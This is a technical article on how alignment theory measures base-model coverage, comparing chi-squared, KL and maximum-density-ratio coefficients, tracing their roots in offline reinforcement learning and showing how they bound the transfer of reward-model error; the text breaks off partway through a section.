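# Chi-squared, KL and maximum-density-ratio measures of base-model coverage in alignment theory

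## What coverage means and three ways to measure it

In AI alignment theory, coverage is the extent to which a language model already gives probability to good responses. Many alignment methods start from responses that the model produces and favour the better ones. Some raise the probability of responses that people prefer during training. Others leave the model unchanged, draw several responses to each prompt and return one. Both kinds depend on what the starting model is likely to produce. A good response that the model gives once in a hundred attempts is easy to find and reinforce, but one that it gives once in a trillion attempts will almost never turn up.

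Theorists measure coverage by comparing the base model with some better distribution over responses. The three common measures are the maximum density ratio, the chi-squared coverage coefficient and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For the same pair of distributions, one measure can be near its minimum while another is infinite, so readers can't interpret a theorem that assumes good coverage without knowing which measure it uses.

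### The alignment problem

The base model, written π_ref, is the language model from which an alignment method draws responses. It may already have been fine-tuned, since "base" only means that the method starts from it. For a fixed prompt, such as a maths question or a request for a summary, π_ref(y) is the probability that the base model responds with y. The model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so π_ref(y) is the product of each token's probability given the prompt and the tokens before it.

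Each response y has a true reward r*(y), a number between 0 and some maximum R_max that expresses how good the response is. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples agreement with human preferences, passing a proof checker and passing a suite of unit tests. The method has no access to this number, and for open-ended tasks nobody does. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) points out that developers mostly train on comparisons between two responses, without numerical rewards. Developers then usually fit rewards to the comparisons by assuming the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a judge prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Sriraman and Block question whether a true numerical reward exists in such cases or only a ranking of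 responses, though most of the theory assumes that the reward exists.

What the method does have is a learned reward r̂(y), the output of a reward model that imitates r* imperfectly. The reward-model error ε_RM is the root-mean-square gap between the two on the base model's own responses:

ε_RM² = average of (r̂(y) − r*(y))² over y drawn from π_ref

Averaging over the base model's responses follows common practice, since developers tend to train reward models on responses from the same model they will then improve. But a response that the base model almost never produces adds almost nothing to ε_RM, however far its learned reward is from the true reward.

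Judging a method also requires a comparator, π*, which is some better distribution over responses. The method's regret is the comparator's expected true reward minus the method's own. The comparator need not be the best possible distribution, and often it shouldn't be. Suppose the single best response to a prompt is 100 tokens long and the base model gives each of its tokens probability one half. The whole response then has probability 2^−100, or about 8 × 10^−31. No method that draws from the base model could realistically match a comparator that always gives this response, so a guarantee against that comparator would be empty. A method can approach the reward of a comparator that spreads its probability over many good responses. Theorems in this area typically bound the regret against any comparator, and the bound grows as the base model covers that comparator less well.

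The simplest method is best-of-n, which draws n independent responses from the base model and returns the one with the highest learned reward. Huang, Block and colleagues analyse it within what they call the sample-and-evaluate framework, where a method may only draw responses from the base model and read their probabilities and learned rewards. The framework measures computation by the number of draws. Raising n makes the batch more likely to contain a good response, but also more likely to contain a poor response with a mistakenly high learned reward, which best-of-n will then return. This failure is known as reward hacking or overoptimisation. Poor coverage makes it worse because a method must draw more responses to find a good one.

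### The density ratio and its three summaries

All three measures summarise one function, the density ratio:

w(y) = π*(y) / π_ref(y)

A value of 100 means the comparator gives the response a hundred times as often as the base model does, and a value below 1 means the comparator gives it less often. The average of w over the base model's responses is always 1, because π_ref(y)w(y) = π*(y) and the probabilities π*(y) sum to 1. The average therefore can't measure coverage, and useful summaries depend instead on how unevenly w is spread around 1. If the comparator gives positive probability to a response that the base model cannot produce, w is infinite for that response and every measure below is infinite too.

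- The maximum density ratio, C_∞, is the largest value of w(y) over all responses. Papers also call it uniform coverage or L-infinity coverage.
- The chi-squared coverage coefficient, C, is the average of w(y) over the comparator's responses.
- The KL divergence, KL, is the average of log w(y) over the comparator's responses. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

Offline reinforcement learning, where quantities of this kind originated, knows C_∞ and C as concentrability coefficients.

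The coefficient C has a second form, which follows in one line from π*(y) = π_ref(y)w(y):

C = Σ π*(y)w(y) = Σ π_ref(y)w(y)²

So C is also the average of w² over the base model's responses, which makes it a mean square under π_ref, like ε_RM². Since w has mean 1 under the base model, its variance there is C − 1. This variance is the standard chi-squared divergence between the two distributions, and it gives the coefficient its name. C is therefore at least 1, and equals 1 only when the comparator and the base model are the same.

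KL is on a logarithmic scale, so the fair comparison is between e^KL, C and C_∞. Under the comparator, e^KL is the geometric mean of w, C is its arithmetic mean and C_∞ is its maximum. Jensen's inequality settles the first step of the ordering: the logarithm is concave, so the average of log w cannot exceed the logarithm of the average of w, which gives KL ≤ log C. The second step is immediate, because an average cannot exceed the largest value. KL is also never negative, and so

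1 ≤ e^KL ≤ C ≤ C_∞

Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, place all three on a single scale. The Rényi divergence of order α, for positive α other than 1, is

D_α = (1/(α − 1)) log Σ π*(y)^α π_ref(y)^(1−α)

The sum inside the logarithm is the comparator's average of w^(α−1), so e^D_α is a power mean of w with exponent α − 1. At order 2 this is the arithmetic mean, C, so D_2 is log C. D_α tends to KL as α approaches 1 from below, and to log C_∞ as α goes to infinity. Van Erven and Harremoës prove by Jensen's inequality that D_α never falls as α rises. They also show that, over the orders where it is finite, D_α is constant only when the comparator is the base model conditioned on some event, which means restricted to a subset of responses with their relative probabilities unchanged.

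A small C_∞ guarantees a small C, and a small C guarantees a small KL, but neither implication holds in reverse. A regret bound in terms of C is therefore stronger than the same bound in terms of C_∞, and the same bound in terms of KL would be stronger still if it were true. If a set of responses has probability p under the comparator and q under the base model, then C is at least p²/q, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. C can therefore stay moderate despite huge density ratios only if the comparator seldom gives the responses where they occur. Sriraman and Block prefer a curve to a single number. Their curve plots the excess mass above M, which is the comparator probability lost when the density ratio is cut off at M.

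The same measures apply to any distribution over responses, including the one that a method produces. Best-of-n can return a response only if at least one of its n draws produced it, which has probability at most nπ_ref(y). The density ratio of best-of-n against the base model is therefore at most n, a fact that Huang, Block and colleagues use in their analysis. If there are no ties and every single response has negligible probability, the exact ratio is nq^(n−1) for a response that outscores a fraction q of the base model's output. For n = 100, the maximum ratio is 100, the chi-squared coefficient is about 50 and e^KL is about 37.

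### Length, grouping and averaging over prompts

All three measures can become very large for long responses. Van Erven and Harremoës show that Rényi divergences add over independent parts, so e^KL, C and C_∞ multiply. If a response consisted of 1,000 independent tokens, each with C = 1.01, C for the whole response would be 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. Real tokens depend on one another, so the calculation only illustrates how fast small differences compound. Outside tasks with right-or-wrong rewards, Sriraman and Block consider a bounded density ratio (a finite C_∞) an unlikely assumption for reasonable comparators, because modern models write such long responses.

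By contrast, grouping responses by a shared feature can't increase any of the three measures, which follows from a data-processing inequality proved by Van Erven and Harremoës. For a maths problem where both the true and the learned reward depend only on the final answer, one can compute coverage over answers instead of full written solutions. The base model may cover the right answer well even if it gives tiny probability to each way of writing out the solution.

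Huang, Block and colleagues define the coefficient separately for each prompt. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, study training on a whole dataset and average C over the distribution of prompts. This average can hide large differences between prompts. If C is 1 on 99% of prompts and 10,001 on the remaining 1%, the average is 101. The definitions and examples here concern a single prompt unless stated otherwise.

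### Conflicting names and constants

Papers use different constants, so a reader who moves between them can easily be wrong by a factor of two or by a square root. The standard chi-squared divergence is the base model's average of (w − 1)², which expands to C − 1. Sriraman and Block use this version. Both papers led by Huang add a factor of one half, so their divergence D satisfies C = 1 + 2D. If C is 100, the standard divergence is 99 and theirs is 49.5. Huang, Zhan and colleagues therefore write the familiar bound KL ≤ C − 1 as KL ≤ 2D.

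Their paper also, confusingly, uses the same symbol for both D and C. The symbol first stands for D, but a few lines later it stands for C in a training objective that subtracts β times a chi-squared penalty from the expected reward. A footnote explains that the two versions differ only by a scaling and a shift, which do not matter for a penalty in an optimisation problem. That is true of the family of solutions, but a particular value of β does not carry over, because a weight of β on D has the same effect as a weight of β/2 on C.

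The name "L1 coverage" also causes confusion. Huang, Zhan and colleagues call C the L1 coverage coefficient because it is the average of w, to the first power, under the comparator. C is also the average of w² under the base model, so one could as reasonably call it a squared L2 norm.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) defines a "chi-squared coverage coefficient" as the square root of one plus the standard divergence, so it is 10 where C is 100. The coefficient compares joint distributions over prompts and responses, since a developer may train the reward model on different prompts from those that users later send. The paper bounds the coefficient by a product of two factors, one for the shift in prompts and one for the shift in responses. The second factor is the square root of the average of w² for the prompt where that average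 is largest.

Rényi divergences also come in more than one normalisation. *Variational Representations and Neural Network Estimation of Rényi Divergences* (2020) divides by α(α − 1) where van Erven and Harremoës divide by α − 1, which halves the value at order 2. With C at 100, the order-2 divergence is 4.61 nats under van Erven and Harremoës's convention and 2.30 under the other. In an appendix, Huang, Block and colleagues similarly include a prefactor of 1/α in a general coefficient of order α. As written, the formula gives C/2 at order 2, although they state that it gives C. Dropping the prefactor makes the formula give C.

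### Three worked examples

The three examples below show how much the measures can differ. The table gives the value of each measure, with the two settings of the third example on separate rows.

| Example | KL (nats) | e^KL | C | C_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat case | 4.61 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rare-set case | 1.06 | 2.9 | 10,001 | 100,000 |
| Exponential-tail case, t = 1/4 | 0.046 | 1.05 | 1.125 | infinite |
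| Exponential-tail case, t = 1/2 | 0.31 | 1.36 | infinite | infinite |

**The flat case.** Suppose a question has a set of correct responses, and the base model gives one of them with probability 0.01. Let the comparator be the base model restricted to this set, so that it never gives a wrong response and gives the correct ones in the same proportions as the base model does. Every correct response then has density ratio 1/0.01 = 100, and every wrong one has ratio 0. Under the comparator, w is constant, so its geometric mean, arithmetic mean and maximum are all 100. The second form of C gives the same result, since 0.01 × 100² = 100. This is also the average number of draws the base model needs to produce its first correct response.

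Among comparators confined to the correct set, the one that keeps the base model's proportions has the lowest value on all three measures. Suppose the set contains two responses, with base probabilities 0.009 and 0.001, and the comparator instead gives each of them half the time. The density ratios are about 56 and 500, so e^KL is about 167, C is about 278 and C_∞ is 500. Treating the two responses as a single outcome, "correct", reduces all three to 100, which is consistent with the data-processing inequality.

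Huang, Block and colleagues use the flat case to interpret their experiments on maths and multiple-choice benchmarks, where a response is either right or wrong. They describe the comparator as uniform over the correct answers and conclude that C and C_∞ are equal. The two-response example shows that this conclusion needs a slight qualification. It holds if the comparator keeps the base model's proportions among the correct responses, or if all correct responses are counted as a single outcome.

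**The rare-set case.** Now let some set of responses have probability 10^−6 under the base model and 0.1 under the comparator. Within the set, and likewise outside it, responses keep their relative weights. One may think of an unusual line of argument that the base model almost never takes and that the comparator takes one time in ten. The density ratio is 0.1/10^−6 = 100,000 inside the set and about 0.9 outside it, so C_∞ = 100,000. The other two measures follow by averaging over the comparator's responses:

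C ≈ 0.1 × 100,000 + 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 10,001

KL ≈ 0.1 × log 100,000 + 0.9 × log 0.9 ≈ 1.15 − 0.09 = 1.06

The gap arises because KL uses the logarithm of the ratio. A ratio of 100,000 becomes 11.5 nats, and weighting that by the comparator's one-in-ten frequency gives about 1.15. More extreme numbers widen the gap. When the probability is 10^−12 under the base model and 0.001 under the comparator, KL is only 0.02, while C is about one million.

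Whether the small KL or the large C is more informative depends on the question. KL is badly misleading about how hard it is to reproduce the comparator's behaviour inside the set, since 1,000 draws from the base model have only a 0.1% chance of hitting the set even once. It is less misleading about how much reward is at stake. The comparator and the base model differ in where they put one tenth of their probability, so even the unaltered base model has regret of at most about 0.1 R_max.

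**The exponential-tail case.** In the last example the density ratio has no upper limit. Index responses by a number u ≥ 0, and let the base model have density e^(−u), so that large values of u are exponentially rare. The comparator has density (1 − t)e^(−(1−t)u) for some t between 0 and 1. It too prefers small u, but its tail is heavier. The density ratio is

w(u) = (1 − t)e^(tu)

This grows without bound for every positive t, however small, so C_∞ is always infinite. The coefficient C is the integral of e^(−u)w(u)² over u, which converges only if t is below one half:

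C = (1 − t)²/(1 − 2t) for t < 1/2, and C is infinite for t ≥ 1/2

For KL, one needs only the comparator's average of u, which is 1/(1 − t):

KL = log(1 − t) + t/(1 − t)

At t = 1/4, the coefficient C is (9/16)/(1/2) = 1.125, barely above its minimum, although the maximum density ratio is infinite. C stays small because the comparator puts little probability on the region where w is large. As t approaches 1/2, C climbs quickly while KL barely changes. At t = 0.49, C is about 13 and KL is 0.29; at t = 1/2, C is infinite and KL is only 0.31. The Rényi divergence of order α is finite exactly when αt < 1, so as the tail gets heavier, the divergences of higher order become infinite first.

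A tail can also make the divergence of every order above 1 infinite while KL stays finite. In van Erven and Harremoës's example, the comparator has density e^(−2|x|), the base distribution is standard normal, and KL is about 0.17 nats. No coefficient built on a higher power of w would give a useful guarantee in this case.

Comparators of this form arise naturally in alignment. Suppose a developer maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. As Huang, Zhan and colleagues recall, we get the optimal distribution by multiplying each base probability by e^(reward/β) and rescaling the result. If the reward is u and β = 1/t, applying this to the base density e^(−u) gives exactly the comparator above. The standard theory caps rewards at R_max, which keeps the density ratio finite, but the cap may help little in practice because the ratio can still be of order e^(R_max/β).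 When R_max/β = 20, that is close to 500 million.

Huang, Block and colleagues use a discrete, capped variant of the t = 1/2 case in one of their proofs. The base model gives response i = 1, 2, 3, … probability 3/4^i. The comparator gives it probability 2^−i up to a cut-off I, after which the density ratio stays fixed at 2^I. Each response up to the cut-off adds 2^−i × 2^i/3 = 1/3 to C, and the responses beyond it add 1 in total, so C = 1 + I/3, while C_∞ = 2^I. With a cut-off of 30, e^KL is about 1.33, C is 11 and C_∞ is more than a billion. The construction is artificial, but Huang, Block and colleagues argue that it reflects the structure of language modelling, where models compute probabilities by exponentiating scores and the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length.

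## The origin of coverage coefficients in offline reinforcement learning

The maximum density ratio and the chi-squared coefficient both come from offline reinforcement learning, which studies how to choose actions well using only records of past decisions. For example, a hospital may want to use years of records of treatments and outcomes to find a better treatment policy without experimenting on patients. Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2008) describe a similar situation in industrial control, where engineers often collect data in field experiments and learning starts only afterwards. The learner's estimates are worst for actions that rarely appear in the records, and it can't correct them by trying those actions. A learner that picks the action with the highest estimated reward is therefore likely to pick one whose reward it has overestimated.

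Theorists describe the problem in terms of states and actions. In state s (a patient's condition), a policy π picks an action a (a treatment), the learner receives a reward and the state changes. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The policy's occupancy d_π(s, a) is the share of its discounted time that it spends taking action a in state s:

d_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

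The logged data follow a distribution μ(s, a) over state-action pairs. The ratio d_π/μ corresponds to the density ratio w between a comparator and a base model. Concentrability coefficients summarise this ratio or a closely related one.

### Coefficients that cover every policy

The first coverage coefficients were used to bound a policy's loss by the average error of the estimated values. Older theorems used the largest error at any state, but regression methods minimise an average error over the data and can leave large errors at a few states. *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration* (Munos, 2003) gave bounds in terms of average squared errors for a method that alternates between estimating the current policy's value and switching to the policy that looks best under the estimate. *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration* (Munos, 2007) did the same for a method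 that repeatedly fits a value function to one-step predictions from the previous fit. The bounds rely on the fact that if a policy visits no state more than K times as often as the data do, the average error over the states it visits is at most K times the average error over the data.

The 2007 paper uses two kinds of coefficient, both built from maximum ratios of state distributions. The simpler one divides the probability of moving to a state in one step by that state's probability in the data, and takes the maximum over all starting states, actions and next states. For the other, Munos takes the largest ratio that any sequence of m policies can produce at any state after m steps, then averages these maxima over m with discounted weights.

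The one-step and discounted coefficients can differ widely, as in a chain of N states where the learner moves left or right, each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and the two end states are absorbing. With data spread evenly over the states, the one-step coefficient is N, because an end state leads to itself with certainty. But even a policy that always moves left accumulates probability at the end state only gradually, and the m-step ratio is at most 1 + 0.9m. At γ = 0.9, the discounted coefficient in Munos's value-iteration bound is therefore at most about 18 for any N.

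*Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári, 2010) replaced the maximum over states with an average. Its coefficients use the square root of the average squared ratio over the data. The quantity under the square root is the second form of C, applied to future states instead of responses. As in the exponential-tail case, averaging helps when the ratio is large only in states the policy rarely visits.

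The paper's example of the gain is less convincing. It considers a policy that drifts to one end of a chain and stays there, so that with uniform data the maximum ratio tends to N and the paper's coefficient to √N. All the probability sits on one state, so C and C_∞ both equal N, and the gap comes entirely from the square root. The paper infers that the factor multiplying the root-mean-square error falls from order N^(1/2) to order N^(1/4). But its theorem squares the coefficients before taking a root, which gives √N, the same as the older bound. No smaller factor could work when converting the error from one distribution to the other, because an error of 1 on the end state and 0 elsewhere has root-mean-square size 1/√N over the data but averages 1 over the states where the policy ends up.

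Second-moment coefficients like this are still used. *Deep Distributional Learning with Non-crossing Quantile Network* (2025) assumes that a discounted sum of root-mean-square ratios for state-action pairs is finite, where each term is the worst case over all sequences of policies.

In *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Jiang (2019) examined whether learners need such an assumption, using a simplified all-policy condition. It requires that, at every time step and for every policy, no state-action pair be more than a fixed number of times as likely as in the data. To show that some restriction is necessary, they use a tree in which the learner picks a branch at each step and receives a reward only at the end. Every leaf gives a reward of 1 with probability one half, except for one that does so slightly more often. With two branches and 30 steps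 there are more than a billion leaves, and the number of samples needed to find the best leaf grows in proportion to the number of leaves. Even the best choice of data doesn't help, because any data distribution gives some leaf a probability of at most 2^−30, and a policy that always reaches that leaf has a ratio of at least 2^30.

Good coverage therefore depends on the environment as well as on the logged data. Chen and Jiang identify one favourable case, in which a small number of hidden states generate the complicated observations, such as images, that the learner sees. Some data distribution then keeps the maximum ratio to at most the number of hidden states times the number of actions. Their tree does not show, however, that the data must cover every policy. The tree is difficult because the good leaf may be one that the data barely cover, in which case the data also fail to cover the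 best policy.

Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, brought the coefficient close to its modern form. They average the squared ratio of discounted state-action occupancies, d_π/μ, over the data and take the worst case over the policies that the algorithm might output. For a single policy, this is exactly C with occupancies in place of response probabilities. They regard the switch from a maximum to an average as less important than their other improvement, which is to compare whole occupancies instead of the distribution at each time step. For example, a long chain with only one action has only one possible policy. If the data have exactly that policy's occupancy, the occupancy ratio is 1 everywhere. But the policy is certain to be in one particular state at each step, and that state has a probability of at most 1 − γ in the data. A per-step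 coefficient is then at least 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99.

### Why greedy choice needs all-policy coverage

All these coefficients take a worst case over many policies, including terrible ones. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) object in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* that this makes easy problems look impossible. In medical records, for example, physicians may almost never choose a treatment with a poor prognosis. The all-policy coefficient is then huge or infinite, even if another physician's good policy appears in the data many times. They make the same point with a two-armed bandit, which has one state and two actions, or arms. The data may cover the good arm well, but a policy that always picks the rarely logged bad arm still makes the coefficient large.

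The objection is fair, but a learner can't drop the assumption and change nothing else. Suppose a log contains 1,000 pulls of 101 arms. One good arm always gives a reward of 0.5 and was pulled 900 times. Each of the other 100 poor arms was pulled once and gives a reward of 1 with probability one quarter and 0 otherwise. If we take the log's frequencies as μ, the good arm has probability 0.9. A comparator that always picks it has C = C_∞ = 1/0.9, or about 1.11, which is nearly perfect coverage. A policy that always picks the same poor arm has a ratio of 1,000.

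A greedy learner picks the arm with the highest average reward in the log. It errs if any of the 100 poor arms returned a reward of 1 on its only pull. The chance that none did is 0.75^100, or about 3 in 10 trillion, so the learner almost certainly picks a poor arm and loses a quarter of a point per pull. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, prove that this failure can also occur with large logs. For any log size of at least 500 pulls, there is a bandit whose best arm has a ratio of at most 1.1 but on which the greedy learner's expected regret is close to 0.3.

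More data on the poor arms would solve the problem. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean, 74 pulls of each poor arm bring the chance of a mistake below 1%. That is 7,400 pulls of arms the learner should never choose.

The reason becomes clear when we split the regret into three parts. Let c be the comparator's arm and g the arm that the learner picks. Then

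r*(c) − r*(g) = [r*(c) − r̂(c)] + [r̂(c) − r̂(g)] + [r̂(g) − r*(g)]

The first bracket is the estimation error on the comparator's arm. The middle bracket is never positive for a greedy learner, because g has the highest estimate. The last bracket is the overestimate on the arm the learner picked. That could be any arm, so the data must cover all of them.

### Pessimism and single-policy coverage

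The remedy is pessimism, which means judging each arm by a cautious estimate that is lower when there is less data on the arm. Rashidinejad and colleagues subtract a penalty b(a) from each arm's average logged reward r̂(a). They make b(a) proportional to 1/√N(a), where N(a) is the number of times arm a appears in the log, and set it so that, with high probability, every arm's true reward lies within b(a) of r̂(a). The learner then picks the arm with the highest lower confidence bound, r̂(a) − b(a).

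With their constants, the penalty in the example is about 0.08 for the good arm and 2.47 for an arm with a single pull. The good arm scores 0.42. A poor arm whose single pull gave a reward of 1 scores −1.47, so the learner picks the good arm.

Replacing r̂ with the cautious estimate in the three brackets shows why this works in general. The last bracket can no longer be positive, because a cautious estimate does not exceed the true reward. The middle one cannot be positive either, because the learner picked the arm with the highest cautious estimate. Regret is therefore at most the first bracket, which is at most 2b(c). This bound depends only on how well the log covers the comparator's arm, not on how well it covers the others. If that arm has probability 1/C in a log of n pulls, it appears about n/C times, and the regret bound is of order √(C/n), up to logarithmic factors. The learner therefore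 needs about C/ε² logged pulls, again up to logarithmic factors, to bring its regret below ε.

Theorists call this single-policy coverage, or single-policy concentrability. The guarantee applies to any comparator, and the learner need not know the comparator or its coefficient in advance, but the guarantee is weak for comparators that the log covers poorly. If one of the rare arms in the example gave a reward of 1 every time, the pessimistic learner would still reject it after a single pull and get half a point less per pull than the best policy.

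Rashidinejad and colleagues define their coefficient as the maximum ratio of the optimal policy's state-action occupancy to the data distribution. In a bandit, using the average instead of the maximum gives the same value, because an optimal policy that always picks the same arm has only one positive ratio. They prove that when this ratio is at least 2, no method can improve on the √(C/n) rate by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case. Below 2, the best arm accounts for more than half the logged data, and choosing the most frequently logged arm does better, with an error that falls exponentially in n. A pessimistic method can't match both rates unless the case is known in advance. With two or more contexts, however, it is close to optimal for every value of the coefficient.

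For problems with many steps, Liu and colleagues apply pessimism by estimating how common each state-action pair is in the data and assigning a future value of zero to any pair below a threshold. The learner competes with every policy that rarely enters the excluded region. They also assume an upper limit on how concentrated any policy's state distribution can be, and this limit divided by the threshold replaces the maximum ratio in their bound. Earlier algorithms checked only how often an action appeared in the data given the current state. Liu and colleagues show that those algorithms can fail when the state itself is rare, because the data then contain little information about any action there, so coverage in problems with many steps must concern states and actions jointly.

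Jin and colleagues (2021) had developed a similar pessimistic method, but Rashidinejad and colleagues note that its guarantee did not state explicitly how regret depends on coverage. Xie and colleagues (2021) and Zhan and colleagues (2022) extended pessimism to settings that are general enough for large models, at least statistically. According to Huang, Zhan and colleagues, implementing these later algorithms requires either departing from the theory or making unrealistic assumptions.

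The table shows how the coefficients differ in what they compare, how they summarise it and which policies the data must cover.

| Work | Ratio to the data of | Summary | Policies covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munos (one-step) | Next-state probabilities | Maximum | All |
| Munos (discounted) | Future-state distributions | Maximum over states, averaged over time | All |
| Farahmand and colleagues | Future-state distributions | Root mean square | All |
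| Chen and Jiang | State-action distributions at each step | Maximum | All |
| Xie and Jiang | State-action occupancies | Mean square | All that the algorithm might output |
| Liu and colleagues | State-action distributions | Maximum outside the excluded region | Those that rarely enter the excluded region |
| Rashidinejad and colleagues | State-action occupancies | Maximum | Comparator only |

### From logged actions to language models

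Alignment fits this framework as a problem with a single step. Huang, Zhan and colleagues treat the prompt x as the context, the whole response y as one action and the base model as the policy that produced the data. If prompts come from a distribution ρ, a policy π produces the pair (x, y) with probability ρ(x)π(y|x), and the data contain it with probability ρ(x)π_ref(y|x). The prompt distribution cancels:

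ρ(x)π*(y|x) / (ρ(x)π_ref(y|x)) = π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = w(y)

If the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the prompts in the data, the difficulty with rare states also disappears, because the policy does not influence which prompts it receives. A language model's developer can also compute π_ref(y|x) exactly, whereas Liu and colleagues must estimate how common each state-action pair is and include the error of that estimate in their regret bound.

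All-policy coverage coefficients are too large to be useful for language models if any response distribution counts as a policy. A response is a path through a tree like Chen and Jiang's, with one branch at each step for each possible token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens, so the base model must give at least one of them a probability of about 10^−470 or less. A policy that always returns that response has a density ratio of at least about 10^470. Guarantees for language models therefore need either single-policy coverage or strong assumptions about how the rewards of different responses are related.

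*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) was an early application of pessimism to human feedback. It assumes that the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response, and estimates the weights from people's preferences between responses. Huang, Zhan and colleagues report that standard training methods depend on all-policy coverage even in this simple setting, while the paper's pessimistic method achieves regret of order √(poly(C_∞, d)/n) from n comparisons. Here C_∞ is the maximum density ratio of the comparator alone, and poly stands for some polynomial. The paper's actual coefficient is finer than C_∞, because with linear rewards the data need to cover combinations of features and not each response separately. The result doesn't apply directly to large language models,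 whose rewards and policies are not linear in a fixed list of features.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues tried to remove that restriction with chi-squared preference optimization, a training method whose guarantee depends on the comparator's average ratio C. They call single-policy coverage the "gold standard" for the number of samples a method needs. The base model has C = 1 against itself, so the guarantee also ensures that training never makes the model much worse than the base model. But this guarantee relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption that preferences come from numerical rewards. For general preferences, where people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the goal is instead to find an equilibrium between competing policies. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough in this setting, and give a method that works under a stronger condition that is still much weaker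 than all-policy coverage.

Recent work in reinforcement learning keeps the single-policy standard but summarizes the ratio in different ways. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, defines coverage by the maximum occupancy ratio of the optimal policy and describes this as a much weaker assumption than all-policy coverage. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, use an average instead. They study logs in which only a few entries have reward labels, so the learner must fit a reward model to those and use it to label the rest. Assuming linear rewards and transitions, they bound the regret by a term that depends only on the unlabelled log plus a term proportional to the root-mean-square uncertainty of the reward model, averaged over the optimal policy's occupancy.

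In the linear theory, their measure of uncertainty for a feature vector φ is √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the labelled examples plus a small constant multiple of the identity matrix. If every arm has its own feature, the uncertainty for an arm with N labels is about 1/√N, the same form as the penalty in the bandit example. If the optimal policy always picks the same arm, the uncertainty term for n labels is then of order √(C/n), up to logarithmic factors and the number of features.

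## How coverage controls the effect of reward-model errors

A reward model that is accurate on the base model's responses may be much less accurate on the comparator's, because the comparator more often produces responses that are rare under the base model. Coverage limits how much larger the average error can be on the comparator's responses. In the bandit example, the factor √C came from counting how often the log contained the comparator's arm. The inequality below gives the same factor for any pattern of errors and any distribution over responses.

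### The chi-squared bound

Let Δ(y) = |r̂(y) − r*(y)| be the size of the error on response y. Since π*(y) = π_ref(y)w(y), the comparator's average error is also a weighted average over the base model's responses:

Σ π*(y)Δ(y) = Σ π_ref(y)w(y)Δ(y)

The right-hand side is the average of a product. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most the root-mean-square of w times the root-mean-square of Δ, both under the base model. The root-mean-square of w is √C, by the second form of C, and that of Δ is ε_RM. Therefore

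average error under π* ≤ √C × ε_RM

If C is 100 and ε_RM is 0.02, the comparator's average error is at most 0.2.

Huang, Block and colleagues state the inequality for any policy, so it also applies to a method's output policy. Suppose a method maximises the learned reward over a set of policies that includes the comparator. As in the bandit, its regret is at most the error on the comparator plus the overestimate on its output. This gives a bound of (√C + √C_out) × ε_RM, where C_out is the coefficient for the output policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues derive a bound of this kind for preference training. Without pessimism, nothing keeps C_out small. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) also measures the coverage of a method's output, using the chi-squared divergence. The output in that case is a base model reweighted by the exponential of the reward.

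Preference data require a small adjustment because comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model depend only on differences between rewards. A reward model can be wrong by the same constant on every response and still fit the data equally well. Huang, Zhan and colleagues therefore bound the error in the reward difference between a response from the policy and a response from the base model. The density ratio of such a pair is w for the policy's response, so the bound uses the same C. One can also subtract the constant directly. If s is the standard deviation of the signed error r̂ − r* under the base model, the average signed error changes by at most √(C − 1) × s between the base model and the comparator, which vanishes as C approaches 1.

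### Why the factor cannot be smaller

Suppose the error is proportional to the density ratio, so that Δ(y) = k·w(y) for some constant k. Then ε_RM is k√C and the comparator's average error is kC, which equals √C × ε_RM. Such an error exists for every comparator with a finite C, so no factor smaller than √C could hold for all errors. C could also be defined as the largest value, over all errors, of the comparator's squared average error divided by ε_RM².

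When C is infinite and reward-model errors can be unbounded, a finite ε_RM does not bound the comparator's average error. In the exponential-tail case with t = 1/2, the error Δ(u) = e^(u/2)/(1 + u) has a root-mean-square of 1 under the base model, but its average under the comparator is infinite, even though KL is only 0.31. At t = 1/4, C is 1.125, and the comparator's average error is at most 1.06 times ε_RM for every error pattern, even though the maximum density ratio is infinite.

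Knowing more about the errors can give a smaller factor than √C. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, no error exceeds R_max, so an error of exactly k·w is possible only when C_∞ is finite and k is at most R_max/C_∞. Linear rewards restrict the errors more. If r̂ − r* is a weighted sum of a few features φ(y), the factor for the average signed error falls from √C to √(mᵀΣ⁻¹m), where m is the comparator's average of φ and Σ is the base model's average of φφᵀ. This factor never exceeds √C and can be far smaller.

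### The errors that match C_∞ and KL

The maximum density ratio pairs with the mean absolute error. Since w(y) is never more than C_∞,

average error under π* ≤ C_∞ × (average of Δ under π_ref)

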